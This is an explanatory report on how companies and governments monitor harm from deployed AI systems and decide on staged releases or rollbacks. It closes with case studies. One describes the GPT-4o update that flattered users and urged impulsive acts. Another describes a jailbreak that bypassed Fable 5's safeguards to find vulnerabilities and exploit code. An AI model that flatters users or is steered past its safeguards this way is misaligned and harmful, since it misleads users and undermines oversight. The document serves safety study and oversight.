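An outsider who collects complaints rarely knows how much people use a system or what share of harms they report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such complaints can still reveal whether one group suffers more harm than others, by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users.

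Suppose people under 25 make up 20% of users but file 35% of complaints, which is 1.75 times their share of users. This could be because they complain more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The method tests each group repeatedly as reports arrive and corrects for the number of groups. It was tried on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using a fraction of the data researchers had first needed to find them.

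The result depends on the assumed limit of 1.25, which can't be checked using the complaints alone. If a campaign encouraged young users to complain, they could become over-represented without suffering more harm. The method also can't detect harm that rises by the same proportion in every group. If an update doubled the harm in each group, each group's share of the complaints would stay the same.

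### A guaranteed monitor that kept firing

The 5% guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested whether those assumptions held in a working system. The monitor tracked the errors of forecasting models on five data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather, and an alarm made the system adapt faster. If the guarantee had held, about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data would have produced an alarm, but all 135 did, some of them hundreds of times.

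The broken assumption was *exchangeability*, meaning that the scores are equally probable in any order. Forecast errors violate it because a bad hour tends to follow another bad hour. In this system, consecutive forecasts also shared 95 of their 96 time steps. The monitor also changed how the system adapted, which altered the errors it later measured.

Han and Qu confirmed that the code was not at fault. It produced an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial scores, whereas the whole system produced one in all 60 runs on artificial data in which nothing ever changed. During one disturbance in the weather data, the response to false alarms made a model's error 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

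Harm monitors rely on a similar assumption, that harms are reported independently of each other. Complaints that arrive in groups of five about the same faulty answer would violate this assumption. If the company expects one complaint and treats these complaints as independent, its e-value for a doubling of the complaint rate averages about 180 instead of 1 when the rate hasn't changed. An alarm can also influence later reports, for example if it leads the company to pause a release and the pause attracts news coverage.

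Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also publish how often the monitor fires on clean data. A company could replay its monitor on ten past releases that it believes were harmless. With a 5% false alarm rate, it should usually see no alarms and occasionally one. If it saw four, it would need to correct the expected counts or group related complaints before relying on the threshold.

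### How much a quiet period can rule out

Sometimes a monitor reports nothing at all. Suppose people have used a system *n* times and each use has a probability *r* of causing harm. If the uses are independent, the probability of no harm is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ.

The probability of seeing no harms equals 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the rate were above 3/*n*, the probability of seeing at least one harm would be more than 95%, so when none is seen, 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

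The rule assumes that somebody would have reported the harm. If a monitor has a capture rate *c* and its complete period covers *n* conversations, the limit becomes 3/(*cn*). In the invented example, silence until day 60 would give these limits:

| Silent monitor | Conversations covered | Capture rate | Upper limit on harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifier | 59 million | 30% | 0.17 |
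| B: user reports | 46 million | 10% | 0.65 |
| C: hospital reports | 15 million | 20% | 1.0 |
| D: insurance claims | none | 40% | no limit |

If the company ignored C's delay and capture rate and divided 3 by all 60 million conversations, it would get a limit of 0.05 per million, which is 20 times too low. If C's true capture rate were 10%, the correct limit would be 2 per million, and the absence of reports would no longer rule out a doubling of the rate.

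C's limit of 1 per million is also the normal harm rate. Even if the update changed nothing, C should have received about three reports by day 60, with only a 5% chance of receiving none. The company should therefore check that hospital reports are still arriving before it treats a lack of them as reassuring.

A quiet period is informative when the monitor would probably have detected the problem. In 2005 several people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome after receiving a new meningitis vaccine. Davis recounts that the Datalink was already tracking the vaccine and showed no increase in cases. The numbers were small, and a definitive answer required a much larger study, but the result helped officials decide to continue vaccinating.

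A rare catastrophe is much harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance per conversation of helping to cause one, the company would need 30 billion conversations without a catastrophe, even if it were certain to hear of every one. At a million conversations a day, that would take 82 years. If the company replaced the system every 30 days, each version would have only 30 million conversations, enough to exclude rates above 1 in 10 million. At that rate, the system would help cause an average of three catastrophes in the next 30 million conversations.

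Waiting longer would not fully solve the problem, because the rule treats past and future uses as alike. A catastrophe might require a skilled attacker, a more capable system or a crisis that has not yet happened. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database that attributed 211 of its 370 AI incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. If harm depends on someone choosing to cause it, a quiet year may only mean that nobody has tried.

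### Suppressed and staged incidents

Finke considers whether governments that had agreed to limit AI development could relax the limits after a period without incidents. He calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, mainly because safety under the limits does not show that development without them would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident, and companies that wanted to end them would have an incentive to keep quiet about real ones.

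Even a small chance of suppression greatly weakens the evidence from silence. If C were certain to be working, then on day 60 its silence would be 20 times more probable at the normal rate than at the doubled rate. A 1% chance that somebody was blocking all of C's reports would reduce that ratio to about 5. A 20% chance would reduce it to 1.2, and the company could learn almost nothing about the update from the silence.

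Waiting longer does not restore the evidence, because by day 120 C should have received 15 reports at the normal rate. Continued silence would almost certainly mean that the reports were not getting through.

Staged incidents create the reverse problem, because a few false reports can push a running product over its threshold. In the hypothetical example, each report doubles the product, so two false ones would have raised it from 5.7 to 23 on day 60. The company should verify the reports behind an alarm before treating it as proof of harm, but it may want to pause the release while it checks.

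To check for blocked reports, the company can send test reports through each channel. If eight weekly tests all arrive, it can be 95% confident that the channel loses fewer than about 31% of such reports. The people who handle reports should not be able to recognise the tests, or they could let the tests through and still hold back real reports.

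## Setting the size and length of each release stage

On day 60 of the invented example, the evidence is too weak to trigger the statistical alarm, because the running product is 5.7 and the threshold is 20. The company still has to decide whether to keep the update or carry out a *rollback*, which means withdrawing the update and restoring the earlier version.

### The probability at which to roll back

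Either choice can be a mistake. Let *R* be the cost of rolling back a harmless update, such as lost improvements and engineers' time, and let *M* be the cost of keeping an update that has doubled the harm. If the probability of doubled harm is *p*, a rollback has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, and keeping the update has an expected cost of *pM*. Rolling back is cheaper when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

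If missing a doubling is four times as bad as rolling back needlessly, the company should roll back when the probability of a doubling is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. It should roll back if the classifier (A), user reports (B) and hospital reports (C) are independent, which gives a probability of 39%, but keep the update if C's reports only repeat B's, which gives 16%. These two assumptions lead to different decisions whenever a miss is between about 1.6 and 5 times as bad as a needless rollback. Tracing six hospital reports back to their sources would probably help the company decide more than another week of classifier data would.

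This result depends on assuming that an update either leaves harm unchanged or doubles it. Suppose the company also believed beforehand that one update in ten raises harm by 50%, and that missing such a rise is half as bad as missing a doubling. Keeping the update would then have about three times the expected loss of rolling it back, even without C's reports, because a 50% rise fits the other reports well.

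The formula also treats the decision as final. If the company will review the update again in a week, keeping it until then risks only that week's excess harm, which is seven harms if the rate has doubled. The company should compare this with the benefit lost in a week without the update plus the one-off cost of switching versions. When switching is expensive and the next review is close, waiting can be right even if the probability is above 20%.

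### Acting before a statistical alarm

A company can be right to roll back an update long before its sequential test raises an alarm. The alarm threshold of 20 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but it doesn't depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If one update in ten doubles the harm, a running product of 20 corresponds to a 69% probability that the update has done so. A company that waited for the alarm might therefore keep an update that had probably doubled the harm. If keeping such an update is four times as bad as rolling one back unnecessarily, the company should roll back once the product passes 2.25.

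*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that no developer should release a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before fixing it. Developers should respond to every incident, including near misses, as the aviation industry does.

Acting earlier means more needless rollbacks. On day 60, the lower threshold requires 38 reports, and a harmless update has a 1.1% chance of producing that many. But on day 5, three classifier flags are enough, and a harmless update has a 12% chance of producing that many. If the company checked every day, the only general guarantee would be that it rolled back at most 44% of harmless updates. It can reduce needless rollbacks by pausing the release instead of reversing it when it has only a few early reports.

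### How the blind period limits the size of a stage

The company can apply its threshold only to reports that have arrived. While it waits for more reports, it can limit the harm by releasing the update in stages. Each *release stage* has a set number of users and a set minimum length.

Hospital reports take 45 days to arrive. If the update has doubled the harm rate, a full release adds one excess harm a day, or 45 before C can report anything. If the company is willing to accept only 5, it can release the update to 5 ÷ 45 = 11% of its users. In general, the largest acceptable share of users is

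*L* / (*x* × *d*),

where *L* is the number of excess harms the company will accept, *x* is the number a full release would add each day, and *d* is the monitor's delay. A larger company gains nothing from its size. With ten times as many users it would have ten times as many excess harms, so it could release to only a tenth of the share.

At 11% of users, however, C would receive an average of only 0.33 reports by day 60 at the normal rate of harm. If harm has doubled, the average would be 0.67, with a 51% chance of no reports. At the normal rate, all three active monitors together would receive an average of 2.8 reports, compared with 25.3 at full release. With the 20% threshold, the company would roll back after six reports, which would catch about half of all doublings by day 60. At full release, the 20% threshold would catch 97%.

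The company therefore has to choose between limiting the harm and learning about it. To tell a doubled rate from the normal one, with an error rate of about 10% in each direction, it needs enough use of the system to produce roughly 10 reports on average at the normal rate. The next table shows how long that takes, counting reports from all four monitors once their blind periods end.

| Share of users | Days until 10 expected reports | Excess harms by then if harm has doubled |
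|---|---|---|
| 5% | 247 | 12 |
| 11% | 137 | 15 |
| 25% | 85 | 21 |
| 50% | 52 | 26 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 |

A small stage takes longer but causes less harm for the same amount of evidence, because reports from the slow monitors have time to arrive. The minimum is 10 excess harms, because even if every harm were reported immediately, the test would have to run until 10 harms were expected at the normal rate, and a doubling of that rate would add 10 more. The limit of 5 excess harms can therefore be met for C's blind period but not for the whole test.

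Exposure can also begin before the first public stage. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer's internal use of a powerful model carries risks of misuse and misalignment. A company that lets its staff use a model for two months should count that use as exposure and monitor it as it would public use.

### Learning more from a small stage

Waiting is the simplest way to get more evidence from an 11% stage, but it takes 137 days and allows 15 excess harms. The company can do better by raising the share of harms it hears about.

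One way is to follow up with the early users. Suppose the company writes to everyone in the stage a week after a relevant conversation, and half of the people who were harmed reply. By day 60 it can expect 2.9 reports from this source at the normal rate, almost nine times as many as from C. It would have to follow up with some users of the old version in the same way to learn how many replies to expect normally. It would also have to verify the replies. If one person in 10,000 mistakenly blames the assistant for a problem, a million conversations could produce 100 mistaken reports and only one real harm.

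The company can also choose early users it can learn more from. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a similar method for self-driving cars. The method models how the probability of a risky event varies between driving environments, then chooses the next test environment from a permitted set, based on how much the developer would learn there.

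A group of users can reveal more about harm because it asks riskier questions or because it has a higher capture rate, meaning more of its harms get reported. Riskier questions produce evidence sooner, but the company still gets the same number of reports per harm. A clinic that records every injury within a week would have a higher capture rate and would also shorten the blind period. But its staff might notice a wrong dose before anyone took it, so a good result there would not show that the update was safe for people at home. The company could use the clinic for the first stage and a random sample of ordinary users for the second.

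### Rules for moving to the next stage

Many staged releases could follow a fixed timetable, which is easy to plan and hard for an impatient manager to manipulate. But a timetable can look cautious without producing evidence. Suppose the company gives the update to 1% of users for a week, 10% for the next week and 50% for the third, then releases it to everyone. By the end of the third week, the company can expect 1.1 reports from A at the normal rate. B's complete period covers only the first week, when 1% of users had the update, so the company can expect 0.007 reports from B. It can expect none from C or D. Waiting is useful only if it lasts longer than the delay of the monitor the company relies on and enough people use the update in the meantime.

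Long waits also have drawbacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a public release is risky unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. Otherwise, the developer could be using much more capable systems internally than any that outsiders have been able to examine.

A minimum exposure rule requires a certain amount of use instead of time. The required amount can be impractically large for rare harms. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. That falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver.

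Bishop and colleagues propose that the developer estimate how much longer a system can operate before the probability of an accident exceeds an accepted limit, rather than prove that the system is safe for its whole life. They call this period the *confidence horizon*. Each accident-free period extends the horizon and allows more use, and a growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner because it drives more miles each month. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes similar reasoning for aircraft. When regulators certify a new type, they need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

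A simple version shows how slowly this allows a release to grow. If the developer considers every accident rate equally plausible beforehand, the probability of no accident in the next *m* uses, after *n* uses without one, is about

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

For this probability to be at least 90%, *m* can be at most a ninth of *n*. Ten million uses without a catastrophe would justify about 1.1 million more. Bishop and colleagues ask the assessor only for beliefs he or she can defend, and calculate the worst result consistent with them, so they don't have to assume one particular set of prior probabilities. Their method still needs some initial confidence from testing and design, because the first stage has no operating record. It also suits catastrophes better than the harm in the invented example, which happens once a day even when nothing is wrong.

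Another option is to stop the release from growing if any monitor raises an alarm. With the full-release thresholds used earlier, there is an 11% chance that at least one of A, B and C raises a false alarm by day 60. If that applied to each of five stages, the company would hold up 45% of harmless updates at least once. The slow monitors would rarely raise an alarm in a small stage. At 11% of users, B would need three reports by day 60 to do so, and if harm had doubled, it would receive that many in only 8% of cases. A stricter version would let the release grow only once every monitor had enough data and none had raised an alarm, but then no stage could end before day 91.

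A combined threshold applies to the probability, calculated from all the reports, that the update is harmful. The company might roll back above 20%, expand below 5% and otherwise stay at the current stage. The lower threshold comes from the same formula as the upper one. A threshold of 5% is right if expanding a harmful update would be 19 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, which is plausible when the next stage has nine times as many users. At a stage with 11% of users, the probability for a harmless update with a typical number of reports would fall below 5% around day 55.

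By then, the classifier would account for almost three quarters of the expected reports. If the update had made harmful answers harder for the classifier to recognise, a combined threshold could let the update through. Requiring a minimum exposure for B or C would reduce this risk.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting time | Easy to plan and check | May end before slow monitors have any data |
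| Minimum exposure | Ensures a known amount of evidence | Takes very long for rare harms |
| Veto for any monitor | One good monitor can stop a harmful release | Many false alarms, and little power in small stages |
| Combined threshold | Uses all the evidence and the costs of mistakes | A faulty fast monitor can dominate |

### Reversible and irreversible releases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways to limit exposure, including staged release to small groups, access through a controlled online service, and licences that prohibit harmful uses. They differ in how much the developer can undo. A company that hosts its model can withdraw a version from everyone within minutes, although it cannot undo advice users have already followed. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it cannot recall the copies.

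For a hosted update, the combined threshold with a minimum exposure is usually the best choice. The company can correct a mistake at the next review, so it would gain little by holding up nearly half of its harmless updates. It should still set a minimum waiting time, because heavy use on the first day could otherwise meet the exposure requirement before anyone had time to complain.

Publishing weights calls for a much lower threshold, because a miss includes all the harm that the copies will ever cause. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the company should publish only if the probability of excess harm is below 1%. If that probability starts at 10% and reports arrive at the normal rate, getting below 1% takes enough exposure to expect about 8 reports. The company should also require a minimum exposure for every monitor, including the slowest, and let an alarm from any of them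 block publication. False alarms are more acceptable here because they only delay the release.

The company can collect this evidence by hosting the model before publishing its weights. But hosted use shows only what people do with the company's safeguards in place. Once people have the weights, they can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. To estimate how much harm that would cause, the company has to test modified copies itself and allow for what the tests miss.

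### Models replaced before the slow reports arrive

If the company replaces its model every 30 days, C's first reports about a version arrive after the next version has taken over, and D's arrive when the third successor is already in use. The late reports still show what the old version did, and if it caused unusual harm, the company should check whether later versions have the same fault. The company also wants to know how much it can learn from the old record about the current model's harm rate.

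In practice, assessors often either count all the old evidence or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise both habits, since the first leads to overconfidence and the second wastes information. A compromise is the *power prior*, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000 and which counts old data at a fraction of its size. It takes the likelihood, meaning the probability of the old data for each possible harm rate, and raises it to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For *x* harms in *n* uses at a rate *r*, the likelihood is proportional to

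*r*ˣ e⁻ʳⁿ.

Raising this to the power *a* gives the same expression with *ax* harms in *an* uses. If *a* is 0.2, a record of 30 harms in 30 million uses counts as 6 harms in 6 million.

Suppose the new model has caused 4 harms in 2 million uses, with all reports in, and the old model's record, after discounting, counts as 6 harms in 6 million uses. The new data alone give an estimate of 2.0 harms per million uses, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 5.1. Adding the discounted record gives 10 harms in 8 million uses, or 1.25 per million, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 2.3.

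| Fraction of old data counted | Estimated harms per million for the new model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.06 |

The narrower range is convincing only if the two models are similar. If the new model is more harmful, the old data pull its estimated rate down towards the old rate and can make the update look harmless. To test whether the new model is worse, the company should use the old record only to set the normal rate, then compare the new data with that rate. Using the old record to estimate the new model's rate as well would partly assume that the two models are similar.

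### Choosing and defending the fraction

*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two ways to choose the fraction. Experts can set it in advance, or a formula can set it according to how much the old and new data conflict.

Formulas that learn the fraction from the data are biased toward discounting the old data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen et al., 2023) proves for a common family of models that, as the data grow, the estimated fraction goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not go to one if they don't differ. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise finds that these formulas can discount the old data completely but cannot pool it completely with the new. This bias is fairly harmless for a safety decision, because it leads the company to rely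 on the new data. A bigger problem for a new release is that 4 harms are too few to show whether the rates differ.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the fraction that gives the best predictions when the difference is known. For a single unknown rate it is

*a* = 1 / (2*ND* + 1),

where *N* is the amount of old data and *D* measures how much the old and new data differ per unit of use. Measuring use in millions of conversations, with an old rate *r*₀ and a new rate *r*, *D* is

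*r*₀ ln(*r*₀/*r*) + *r* − *r*₀.

In the example, *N* is 30 and *r*₀ is 1. A fraction of 0.2 is best if the new rate is about 40% higher than the old one. If the rate has doubled, the best fraction is 0.05, and the old record is worth about 1.5 million uses. A longer record would hardly help, because old data with a rate this different is never worth more than 1/(2*D*), or about 1.6 million uses. Reznik also shows that counting a large, incompatible record in full is far worse than ignoring it. The fraction doesn't need to be exact, because doubling the best one makes predictions only slightly worse.

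To choose the fraction, the company would need to know the new rate, which the fraction is meant to help it estimate. It can use its past releases instead. If successive versions have typically differed by about 40%, the company can justify a fraction of 0.2. But if nine updates in ten change nothing and one doubles the harm, the fraction that predicts best on average is about 0.35. That fraction works well for the nine updates but badly for the harmful one, which the company most needs to detect. A company deciding whether to expand a release should therefore choose a lower fraction than it would if it only wanted accurate forecasts.

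The record may also include several old versions. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes giving each old data set its own fraction, so the company could count data from the previous version at 0.2 and data from an earlier one at 0.05. It also describes a method that mixes a prior based on the old data with a vague one, and the new data shift the weight between them. If the new model behaves very differently from the old ones, most of the weight shifts to the vague prior.

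The fraction should be zero when the update changes how the harm comes about. If the old model could only give advice and the new one can place orders, the old record contains no information about wrong orders. The fraction should also be zero if the developer has removed a safeguard or opened the product to children for the first time. The company should also use zero if it cannot correct for a change in capture rates, because the old and new counts then measure different things.

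Studies of self-driving cars show how quickly old evidence loses value, even when engineers have good reason to expect no deterioration. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The example keeps the car's software fixed and leaves software changes for future work.

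*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers how much an old version's record counts towards a new one. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old version's fatality-free miles count in full. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version still has to drive many miles of its own, even after the old one has driven 69 million. An AI company that knows one in ten of its updates doubles a harm cannot be certain that its next update is no worse, so it cannot count the old version's record in full.

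Old records may also lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An AI company should therefore record the type of harm, the system version and the kind of use from the start, since it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

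### Formal models of staged release

Several papers published in 2026 use mathematical models to analyze release decisions. Their conclusions conflict partly because they address different problems. One covers how much exposure is acceptable, two cover who should get an AI model first, and one covers how to learn safely from late results.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the damage that would occur without AI. It multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on the form of release. This factor is 1 for a public online service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights.

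Anterola and colleagues calculate that, for a model with the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. This figure assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, but the estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the added damage is proportional to this baseline, the acceptable exposure could be anywhere from about 7.5% at the lowest baseline to 0.75% at the highest. The researchers chose many of the other numbers themselves and say that the calculation should not determine release decisions.

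Exposure of 1.5% also differs from release to 1.5% of users, because exposure depends on who gets access. If skilled attackers are the most determined to get access, a small stage could include many of them, while a larger stage limited to verified hospitals might include hardly any. Anterola and colleagues say the important question is how far safeguards reduce access for the people who would cause most of the harm.

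*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a laboratory's decision about how long to reserve a new model for defenders, who fix software flaws, before attackers can use it. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a repair, and then wait for users to install it. Because attackers have fewer steps to complete, giving both sides a better model at the same time makes attacks more frequent and helps defenders little.

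For the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in the main calculation is 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. Across a range of estimates of the models' abilities, some head start was best in 80–95% of cases, depending on which two models were compared. The best length is much less certain. It falls to 12 weeks if there is one software flaw instead of two, and it depends on a cost of delay that could not be estimated from public data. The estimates of the models' abilities came from five simulated experts, all run on the same language model, GPT-5.1.

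The head start also assumes that attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate of *μ* per year and attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ*, the probability that defenders finish before both the attackers and the public release at time *τ* is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

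With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a 168-day head start would succeed 58% of the time. With slower defenders (0.5) and faster attackers (4), a one-year head start would succeed only about 11% of the time, and so would an unlimited one.

Commey compares a head start with permanently controlled access and with two kinds of open-weight release, which both receive a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 44%, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32%. The model is most useful for identifying what a developer has to measure,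 such as how quickly defenders can use a new model and how soon attackers could get a substitute.

In these three models, the developer does not learn from harm reports during the release. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this kind of learning for a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses between options and sees the losses late. Its algorithm starts by using an experimental policy for a small share of decisions and a trusted policy for the rest. It doubles the experimental policy's share each time the observed losses show that the trusted policy is worse by more than a threshold.

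Losses that have not yet arrived create what Hu and colleagues call "hidden debt", because an experiment's losses can look smaller than they are. Their algorithm therefore raises the threshold by an amount that grows with the square root of the total delay. They prove that the algorithm's expected extra loss compared with the trusted policy stays almost constant, however long it runs, and that it performs nearly as well as possible compared with the best single option.

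The principle implies that the longer the delays, the stronger the evidence a company should require before it expands a release. But the guarantee is too conservative to use as a timetable. Suppose a company makes one decision a day for 1,000 days, learns each result 45 days later, and has a trusted policy that tries each option at least 10% of the time. The allowance for delay alone would be about 6,000, but the true difference in losses over the whole period could not exceed 1,000, so the company would practically never expand the release.

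The trusted policy also has to try every option occasionally, but a company that keeps all its users on the old version doesn't try the new one. The algorithm assumes that every loss eventually becomes known, but C never reports 80% of harms.

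## How developers and governments have acted on monitoring results

The company in the invented example has estimated its capture rates and set a threshold for rolling back, so on day 60 it can calculate which choice the evidence supports. Developers and governments have rarely worked this way. In the best-known cases, they had a few conflicting signals and made a judgement within days.

Some of these decisions followed reports about a system already in use, while others followed the discovery that the monitoring was too weak to rely on. OpenAI also shelved one model because of tests before release rather than monitoring of public use.

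| Decision | Main evidence | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Feedback and usage data after release | OpenAI | Rollback four days after the release began |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | One report of a way around its safeguards | US government | Suspension for almost three weeks |
| Training runs, summer and autumn 2026 | Break-ins during testing and training | OpenAI and Anthropic | Temporary pauses |
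| New Anthropic models, announced November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Anthropic | Pause in general releases until they improve |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests before release | OpenAI | Model shelved |

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

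Before the launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it.

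OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later said this was the wrong call.

Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI had decided beforehand how much the testers' doubts should count. Some invented figures show how this weighting can change a launch decision. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers voice doubts about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their doubts are then four times as probable if the update is faulty, which raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. A good A/B result should not lower that probability if people like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one. But a company that believed the A/B result was four times as probable for a sound update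 would lower it back to 10%. With the 20% rollback threshold from the invented example, the company would delay the launch at 31% and go ahead at 10%.

The favourable evidence also had a common cause, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measure the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new training signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

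The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and user feedback. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI was convinced that they were right. Late that night, to reduce the problem, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

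OpenAI responded quickly because users could see the fault in the answers themselves. If somebody had quit a job because the chatbot praised a bad business plan, the damage might have taken months to appear in any record. OpenAI was right not to wait for that kind of evidence, since restoring the earlier version had little downside.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It now treats behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback before some releases. It committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which gives its expert testers something close to a veto. A veto catches more faults but also delays more sound updates, and the published rules do not specify how many testers have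 to object or how strongly.

### One jailbreak report and a national suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter ordering the suspension came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

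Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) adds that Amazon first shared its findings with Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order.

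The report described a weakness rather than a harm, so it is more like a near miss in aviation than a complaint or a hospital record. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later tested whether eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no developer could release a new one.

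The likelihood ratio shows why this objection has force. Suppose skilled testers would soon find a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour, in 95% of well-protected models and all poorly protected ones. Finding one then raises the odds of poor protection by only about 5%. Suppose they would also find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in 2% of well-protected models and 40% of poorly protected ones. Finding a universal one would multiply the odds by 20. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would probably be found, and no tester had found a universal one.

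Even a small probability of harm could justify a suspension if the model might help somebody attack a power grid, but a threshold low enough for this report to justify suspension would probably have blocked the launch too. Agencies in the same department had tested and approved Fable 5 days before its release, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times. The approval and the suspension are consistent only if the report greatly changed the government's estimate of the risk, or if officials knew something they did not disclose. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of the published case against the suspension comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it.

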